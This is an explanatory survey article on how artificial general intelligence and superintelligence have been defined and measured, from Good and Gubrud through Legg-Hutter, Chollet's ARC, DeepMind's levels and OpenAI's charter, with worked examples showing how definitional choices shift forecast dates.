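# Definitions and forecasts of AGI and superintelligence, and the objections to staged timelines

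## What the words mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means AI far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they intend to build AGI, and researchers, forecasters and investors argue about when it will arrive and how soon superintelligence will follow. Because they have no agreed definition of either term, much of the argument is about what kind of machine each person means.

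In 2023, people looking at the same generation of AI systems disagreed widely about how close AGI was. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay saying that AGI was already here, because large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word in a passage of text, could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In the same year, a survey asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a target close to AGI, and the median answer gave a 50 percent chance of it by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, reports that figure.

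Both answers can be right if generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, as Musser treats them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first language models, which were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas requires only generality, while the researchers in the survey were estimating when machines would also do the work at least as well as people. Musser was writing in September 2026, shortly after OpenAI had suggested that its newest model might amount to AGI. He concluded that the field reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, but that by others the machines still lack essential faculties.

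### Where the terms came from

The idea of superintelligence got a name before AGI did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He added an argument that forecasters still use. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records old forecasts, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

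The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud wanted a term for AI that could run a war economy without people. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to the job. He also doubted that machines would ever only equal people. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass us, because it would never tire, would have direct access to databases and fast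 arithmetic, and could be copied in a factory without twenty years of schooling. Realistically, he thought, AI would develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

Hardly anyone picked the phrase up. It came back around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book of essays on building broadly capable machines. Goertzel told an interviewer in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only later. "Strong AI" was also in use, but Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he avoided it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people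 who had built a chess champion, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The book appeared as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006). Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", defines the term rather differently from Gubrud. It contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that are good at one thing, such as chess or medical diagnosis. An AGI in their sense solves complex problems in many domains and governs itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". It must also learn from its surroundings and get better at new kinds of problem as it gains experience. Gubrud's definition would include a mindless machine that could replace a factory manager, while theirs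 requires a mind, whether or not industry has any use for it. People have therefore disagreed for about as long as the term has existed over whether to define AGI by what a mind is like or by the work it can take over.

Goertzel has never been fully happy with the name either. He points out that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system is better at some problems than at others. This includes human intelligence, which the 2006 chapter describes as "not all that general".

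The term "superintelligence" developed separately. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind ranged from original work in science to wisdom and getting on with people. He left open what it would run on and whether it would have experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, he did not consider them intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His book *Superintelligence* brought the word to the general public in 2014, when the book became a best-seller (The New Yorker, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015).

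Since then, people have often used the two terms interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, introduces its subject as "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and then gives a definition very close to Bostrom's. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use "AGI" mean what he would call ASI. Anyone comparing two forecasts for "AGI" first has to check how each defines the term, because one of them may be a forecast for superintelligence.

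### The choices inside a definition

Even people who distinguish between the terms must make several choices before they can test whether a system is "human-level." In an example with invented figures, a small firm has 300 bookkeeping transactions a month, and an AI system puts 99 of every 100 into the right account. A typical human bookkeeper does equally well, and the best get 999 of every 1,000 right. The system sends about ten puzzling items a month to a person, works only on a screen, and costs $60 for work that a bookkeeper does in an hour for $30. Whether it has reached human level at bookkeeping depends on seven choices. Each row of the table makes one choice stricter and leaves the other six on their easy setting.

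| Choice | Easy setting: the system passes | Strict setting: the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Recording transactions | The whole job, including noticing that a familiar supplier has begun to overcharge |
| Compared with which humans | A typical bookkeeper | The best bookkeepers |
| How well | As well as the human | Better than the human |
| How reliably | 99 percent of entries correct | A whole month without an error |
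| At what cost | Any cost | No more than the human charges |
| With how much human help | A person answers its queries | Nobody does |
| With physical work or without | Screen work only | Opening the post and counting the stock |

Seven choices with two settings each make 128 possible definitions. The system is the same in every row, and it satisfies exactly one of these definitions.

In the reliability row, a system that is 99 percent accurate on each entry has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 right if errors are independent, so it would produce an error-free month about once in twenty. A human with the same error rate would do no better, so a reliability threshold means little without a human figure for comparison.

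The forecast date for AGI can depend on how cheap it must be to run. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, a 2023 blog post, contrasts an AGI that costs $1,000 an hour, a laboratory curiosity, with one that costs $1 an hour, which would be "profoundly transformative". Based on trends at the time, the post estimated that running costs fell by a factor of ten about every two years, so going from $1,000 to $1 would take about six years. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every technical advance and still publish dates about six years apart because only one of them had a price in mind. The post also discusses a paper whose title gives "transformative AGI" less than a 1 percent chance by 2043. That estimate is for human-level robots, bodies included, available in mass quantities at under $25 an hour, so it need not reflect deep scepticism about AI.

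Published definitions usually make some of these choices and leave the rest to the reader. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This establishes that the systems need little human help and roughly how well they must perform, but it gives no price, and "most" is open to interpretation. *AGI*, a short overview by the evaluation organisation METR, uses a narrower definition: AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work, does it as well as an expert, and can complete a complex project over months. This definition still gives no figure for cost or errors.

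A definition can also shift inside a single document. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in their summary as machines outperforming humans at every task, but in their chapter on definitions as machines carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. They disclose that language models did the primary drafting and that they checked and revised the text themselves. They also say that even when the definition is held fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

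### Capability, deployment and impact

The 2023 post has ten items on its list of what a forecaster should specify, and one of them, adoption, is not an attribute of the AI system at all. A system may do the books perfectly while no firm uses it. Three words keep this straight:

- Capability is what a system can do when someone runs it, whether or not anyone uses it for that.
- Deployment is the use of a capability in products, firms and public bodies.
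- Impact is the measurable change in output, employment, security or power that results from the use.

Sarma and colleagues, who divide the path to AGI's effects into three similar stages, give an example of how confusing the stages can make compatible forecasts seem to conflict. One expert predicts "AGI by 2030" and another predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may turn out to be correct, because the first, typically a computer scientist, is predicting when a capability will arrive, while the second, typically an economist, is predicting when its impact will be felt.

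The relevant date depends on the concern. According to the 2023 post, a few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon, whereas transforming the economy would take many millions of copies, probably with bodies. Some people include impact in the definition of AGI. METR mentions definitions that require $100 billion in profits or 10 percent growth of the world economy. Under these definitions, AGI cannot exist until it has had those effects.

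### Ladders and median dates

Forecasters usually give dates for several milestones, a milestone being any condition that a forecast puts a date on. A ladder, or staged timeline, is a forecast that arranges its milestones in a fixed sequence, each reached after the one before. Bostrom's 1998 paper contains a short ladder with two milestones. He first estimated when computers would match the human brain, then considered how fast superintelligence would follow once human-level AI existed. "Linear" describes this one-after-another order, not the rate of progress, so a ladder can be linear even if progress speeds up at each milestone. Gubrud's remark about bypassing human equivalence is an early objection to linearity in this sense, since a machine that is far above people at some tasks and below them at others may never be at a stage that fits the label "human level".

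The dates given for the stages are usually medians. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and the median is the year m for which P(T ≤ m) = 0.5, where T is the year of arrival. Good's "more probable than not" within the twentieth century amounts to a median no later than the end of 2000. The median need not be the most likely year, and arrival could come sooner. Someone whose median is 2047 can consistently hold a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2032 and a 25 percent chance that the thing never arrives. Survey researchers reduce many people's spreads to one figure, so a headline date of 2047 may rest on individual answers that lie decades apart.

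Subtracting the median date for one stage from the median date for the next can also be misleading. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely. In the first, AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050; in the second, the years are 2040 and 2041; in the third, 2050 and 2051. The median dates are 2040 for AGI and 2050 for superintelligence, which are ten years apart, but the wait is twenty years in the first future and one year in the other two.

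## AGI defined by cognitive ability

A median date for AGI is only as clear as the definition of AGI it uses. Some researchers define AGI by cognitive ability, whether or not anyone would pay for its work. Four of their definitions differ enough to affect forecasts. Two are mainly ways to measure intelligence, and researchers could use them to rank systems without calling any of them AGI. The other two set a threshold by comparing machines with people, which makes them easier to forecast but heavily dependent on what "human level" means.

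### Reward in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with Marcus Hutter on a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine without reference to humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from an informal idea of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment responds to those actions and sends back a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a right guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are heavily biased, it may be better to guess none or two, and an intelligent player would eventually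 notice this and switch.

Their formula adds up an agent's success in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
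- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that a simple explanation of the evidence deserves more belief than a complicated one. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers just as well gives 58. The weights fall very fast as complexity increases, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits gets about a billionth.

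Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores low on this measure. Its V is very high for chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program gets some reward in almost every environment.

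Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of K(μ), one would have to run every shorter program to check that none of them describes the environment. Some of these programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggest that a test could approximate the score by generating environments at random, trying the agent in each and weighting the results.

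*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two problems that approximation would not solve. First, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The rules of chess take many lines in most languages, but someone could design a language with a single command for chess, and a measure based on that language would rate Deep Blue as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, though they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to settle it. Second, performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits determines almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Describing any human occupation surely takes more, so a machine that learned to do every job in the economy would gain almost nothing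 in Υ from the jobs themselves.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, Υ, has no established human score. They note that much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward and that no computer could run. Without a human score, a forecaster could predict that machines' Υ will rise, but not the year in which it will pass that of humans.

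### Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task known in advance is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data can produce any level of it. A program may play superb chess, for example, because its designers built in everything they knew about the game, or because it has practised on more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency. By this measure, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that nobody knew of beforehand, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent.

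This makes the learner, and not its finished product, the thing to measure. In Chollet's terms, the procedure that trains a network to play a game is the "intelligent system", while the trained network is a "skill program", a frozen record of what the system has learned so far. To compare two learners fairly, a tester has to take account of their built-in knowledge (their "priors"), their experience, and how far the test departs from what they practised. Chollet gives a formula for the last of these, which he calls generalization difficulty:

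GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

H, like Legg and Hutter's K, measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. "Solution" is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and "training solution" is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training. The numerator is the amount of new program needed to turn the training solution into the solution. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and the training solution lacks 200 of those bits, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the training solution already passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and passing is no evidence that the learner can adapt.

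Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a test built on these ideas. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that Chollet designed 1,000 such tasks by hand and kept some of them hidden so that developers could not prepare for them. The small number of demonstrations limits the solver's experience of each task. To control for built-in knowledge, the tasks rely only on assumptions that people seem to be born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act on goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that space has distances, directions, insides and outsides. The tasks use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet distinguishes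 "local" generalisation, such as classifying new photographs of a familiar kind, from "broad" generalisation to situations that the designer could not foresee. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes ARC as a benchmark for broad generalisation.

An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, and it reflects efficiency only if the assumptions behind the test's design hold. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar puzzles, the model has far more experience than a few demonstrations provide, but its score isn't adjusted for this. Chollet foresaw this problem and wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. A strict reading of his rule might exclude any language model trained on much of the internet.

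*PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models have nearly saturated the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, which prompted the creation of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. It uses ARC-AGI-1 to examine whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. If not, a high score partly measures something other than the ability to learn such rules. A forecaster who uses an ARC score as a milestone therefore needs a separate argument that skill-acquisition efficiency will have risen with the score.

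Legg and Hutter's formula also gives higher scores to quick learners, but an agent with all the right answers built in would score just as well as one that worked them out. Chollet would count the built-in answers against it. Legg and Hutter remark, however, that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Their example concerns brain size, but a similar doubt applies to Chollet's concern with knowledge and practice, because someone who wants to know what a machine will be able to do in 2030 may not care how much practice it needed.

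### Levels set by human percentiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by how well they perform compared with people, rather than by how efficiently they learn. The percentiles come from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), and the entry for the lowest grade of AI comes from *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

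| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly under "Expert Narrow AI". A general system has to cover a wide range of tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. By this standard, the AI systems of about 2024 were already "Emerging AGI", while many people were still forecasting AGI for decades later. Any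 date taken from the framework therefore needs to specify the level.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, so a system's level does not depend on how independently it works. A system could reach the Expert level and still do nothing until someone asks it a question, perhaps because its owners do not trust it with more. Morris and colleagues would count such a system as Expert-level AGI, but it might not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which includes "highly autonomous" in its definition.

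The percentiles make the levels look more exact than they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the Competent level as the 50th percentile "across most tasks", while *Defining AI Agents* describes the levels as minimum thresholds across tasks. A system could reach the 90th percentile on 80 of 100 tasks and do worse than an unskilled person on the other 20. It would be Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but would not even reach Emerging if the threshold applies to every task.

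Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. A system good at a tenth of human tasks and one good at nine tenths of them could both be classed as "narrow". They propose five grades of generality as well, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* makes a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general. The objection seems right for anyone who wants to follow progress, because many systems lie between a Go program and a mind that can do everything. A milestone does need a cut-off, and five grades of generality give forecasters more cut-offs to argue over, but a framework can set a cut-off and still record how general the systems on either side of it are.

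### Ten domains and one score

The most concrete proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The definition covers ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. The paper also reports scores for two OpenAI models.

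| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters up to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
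| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

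Many of the items are easy for people, such as recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation or picking the odd one out from a set of pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks without tying them to a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This protects the definition from developers who train on the questions, but two graders may reach different totals. The definition covers mental abilities but not movement or touch.

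GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 19 of those came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Those three domains account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks, so extending the trend in each domain gives no date for a score of 100. Extending the trend in the total score, from 27 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2025, gives a date about three years later. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score does not describe the best systems of late 2026.

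Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. Adding the domain scores together is also a choice. Suppose one system gets 9 points in every domain, and another gets 10 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage. Both total 90, but the second could not work on anything that required remembering last week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this case and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back. That comparison fits poorly with a simple sum, in which a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another.

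*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to stricter ones in which weak scores count more heavily. Its tables compare the ordinary average with one of the stricter ones, the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. By the geometric mean, the first invented system still scores 90 percent, but the second scores zero. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, while the paper gives a geometric mean of 6.3. Strictly, any zero should make the geometric mean zero. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives the paper's figure, since (100^4 × 0.0001)^(1/5) ≈ 6.3, but replacing it with 1 would give about 40. The geometric mean therefore reveals the gap, but how large the gap looks depends largely on an arbitrary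 small number, which isn't needed when the ten scores are reported separately.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, takes this approach further (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Its ten faculties overlap with the ten domains but include attention, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. Under its protocol, testers give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large group of people and calculate, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total score. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical systems because they think existing tests are not good enough to score real ones,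 especially in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

The two groups would also disagree about what counts as the system's own ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when developers make up for missing long-term memory with a huge working memory, or for unreliable recall with a search tool. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, however it gets its results. They admit that tools can spoil a test, since looking up a historical date shows that a system can search, not that it can remember. A model with a good retrieval tool might therefore do well in memory under one definition and fail under the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-domain test also does not state whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

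### Whether "human level" and "general" are well defined

Legg co-wrote the 2026 framework, nearly twenty years after he and Hutter tried to avoid using humans as the standard of comparison. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects to this comparison, arguing that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them or agreed way to combine the results. He proposes that any claim about AGI should state the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Without them, he says, the claim is neither true nor false.

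The definitions compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that translates Japanese into English better than 60 percent of professional translators would be at the 60th percentile of skilled adults, which Morris and colleagues call Competent. The same system would be above the 99th percentile in a sample of ordinary American adults, because hardly any of them know Japanese.

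But Burnell and colleagues specify which humans they mean, and this is also the best reply to Majumdar. His own framework allows "human level" to have a meaning once a definition names the people, the tasks and the scoring, so his argument applies only to the undefined phrase. Even a careful definition can mislead, though. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share must be higher, but it is still well below half, which means most people would fail this version of the "human-level" test.

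Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is success on 95 percent of tasks and a system succeeds on 95.5 percent. If one task in a hundred is replaced by one that the system always fails, its success rate falls to about 94.5 percent (0.99 × 95.5) and it no longer qualifies. Any pass mark has this property, including the one in a driving test. This is a good reason to publish the score and the mix of tasks with the verdict, but it does not make the verdict meaningless.

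His last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, even when a system is certifying itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies to nearly every interesting question about what programs do. Engineers who test aircraft software face the same limit. No method is right about all possible programs, but engineers can collect strong evidence about one program, and a forecaster needs only that kind of evidence to decide whether a prediction came true.

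Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the word "general". They argue that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way", because evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks, and that we fail to notice the other tasks because we cannot do them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. An ordinary programmer can now write a program that beats him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. If people are not general, a definition that takes them as the model of generality contradicts itself.

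Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument seems stronger, because any ordinary computer is also general in Hassabis's sense, given enough memory and the right program, so the property does not identify what is special about people.

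Chollet made a stronger reply seven years earlier. He agrees that human intelligence is specialised and gives better evidence than the chess example. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they are much worse at finding the longest route and nearly helpless with four-dimensional puzzles. He concludes that generality comes in degrees and is always limited to some range of tasks. He notes that human bodies evolved for something like running on the savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, and that minds have similarly extended to piano playing and algebra. Carlsen fits this account quite well, because he learned chess even though it played no part in human evolution. A machine plays better than he does, but that comparison measures his performance at chess, not how many different things he could have learned.

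Goldfeder and colleagues quote Chollet's remark that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense" and call it a contradiction in terms. But in ordinary usage "general" does not mean unlimited. A general practitioner, for example, does not treat every disease. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. Legg and Hutter's formula does not require this, since it gives partial credit and puts most of the weight on simple environments. Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that a definition modelled on people leaves out valuable things that people cannot do. That is a reason to aim research at a different target, and they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A forecaster can accept this argument and still ask when a machine will match people across the range of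 things that people do.

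## AGI defined by the work it can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A definition by work looks easier to apply than one by mental ability, because employers judge and price work every day. OpenAI's definition has also had unusual practical importance, because the company tied it to a promise about rival developers and, for almost seven years, to part of its contract with Microsoft.

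### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

The charter does not specify how much supervision would stop a system from being "highly autonomous", so the bookkeeping system that refers ten items a month to a person might or might not qualify. Sarma and colleagues call their definition similar to the charter's, but it leaves out autonomy and only requires systems to do most economically valuable work "at or above human level". They explain that it emphasises measurable performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals. Like the definition from Morris and colleagues, it could include a system that waits for instructions between tasks.

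The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so its wording seems to let a collection of narrow programs count as AGI. A thousand such programs, one for invoices, one for X-rays and so on, might together do better than people at most work, although none of them would be general in any ordinary sense.

The word "outperform" in OpenAI's charter requires a system to do better than people, not just match them. A later report in Fortune (2025) gives the company's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version is easier to satisfy because it accepts equal performance and leaves out physical work. The charter does not exclude physical work, so plumbing, nursing and picking fruit all count.

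The word "humans" is ambiguous even after someone has decided whether it means typical workers or the best ones, because workers can now use AI themselves. If an accountant using AI software does better than the software alone, it is unclear whether AI outperforms humans at accounting. "Economically valuable" presumably means that somebody pays for the work, which would include looking after children in a nursery but not looking after one's own.

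OpenAI has not always used this definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This is closer to the definitions based on cognitive ability and does not mention work.

These details matter because OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. It gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means that the median forecast for the rival's AGI is less than two years away. Two people could agree on everything about the rival's machines and still disagree about whether OpenAI should stop competing, because only one of them thinks AGI must be able to do physical work such as plumbing. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

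### Three ways to count "most"

Even if the other phrases are settled, we can decide whether a system does "most" of the work in more than one way. In a hypothetical clinic, the staff work 1,000 hours a week at five tasks, and an AI system does three of them better than they do.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | AI does it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | Yes |
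| Writing reports and letters | 100 | $60 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Billing and appointments | 200 | $30 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Nursing | 400 | $35 | $14,000 | No |
| Cleaning | 200 | $20 | $4,000 | No |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **$40,000** | |
| **AI's share** | **40%** | | **55%** | **3 of 5 tasks (60%)** |

The system does most of the clinic's work as measured by tasks or wages, but not by hours. If the clinic were the whole economy, that economy would contain AGI under the first two measures but not the third.

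Counting tasks is the weakest of the three, because the answer depends on how finely someone has divided up the work. If the clinic's manager lists nursing as four tasks (washing patients, changing dressings, giving medicines and moving people between beds), the same system in the same clinic does three tasks out of eight and no longer passes.

Hours and wages do not have this problem, but they measure different things. An hour of reading scans counts the same as an hour of cleaning when work is measured in hours, but five times as much when it is measured in wages. Wages seem closer to the meaning of "economically valuable", and they favour today's kind of AI, which is better at well-paid desk work than at poorly paid physical work. Wages also have a drawback that appears only once people start using the machines.

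### A target that moves

When a machine takes over a task, the price of the task usually falls. Suppose the clinic gives the three tasks to the AI system at a tenth of what the staff cost. The clinic now spends $2,200 a week on them instead of $22,000, while nursing and cleaning still cost $18,000. The AI's share of spending on work has dropped from 55 percent to about 11 percent (2,200/20,200). By this measure the system no longer does most of the valuable work, even though it is as capable as before and does the same three tasks.

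The drop depends on demand. If lower prices lead the clinic to use ten times as many scans, letters and appointments, spending on the AI's tasks returns to $22,000 and its share to 55 percent. If use grows less than tenfold, the share falls. Counting the hours that people still work is a worse measure, because nobody at the clinic spends time on the automated tasks, so the machine's share is zero.

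Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than two in a hundred do now. Machines now do most of the work that was economically valuable then, and people moved to other kinds of work, which became most of the economy. If "most economically valuable work" always means the work that is expensive at the moment, machines could take over one occupation after another for a long time without qualifying as AGI.

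A definition of AGI based on work stays constant if the list of work is fixed at a date, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. Holden Karnofsky did this in 2016, when he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded research on risks from AI. His post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for either most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of all wages.

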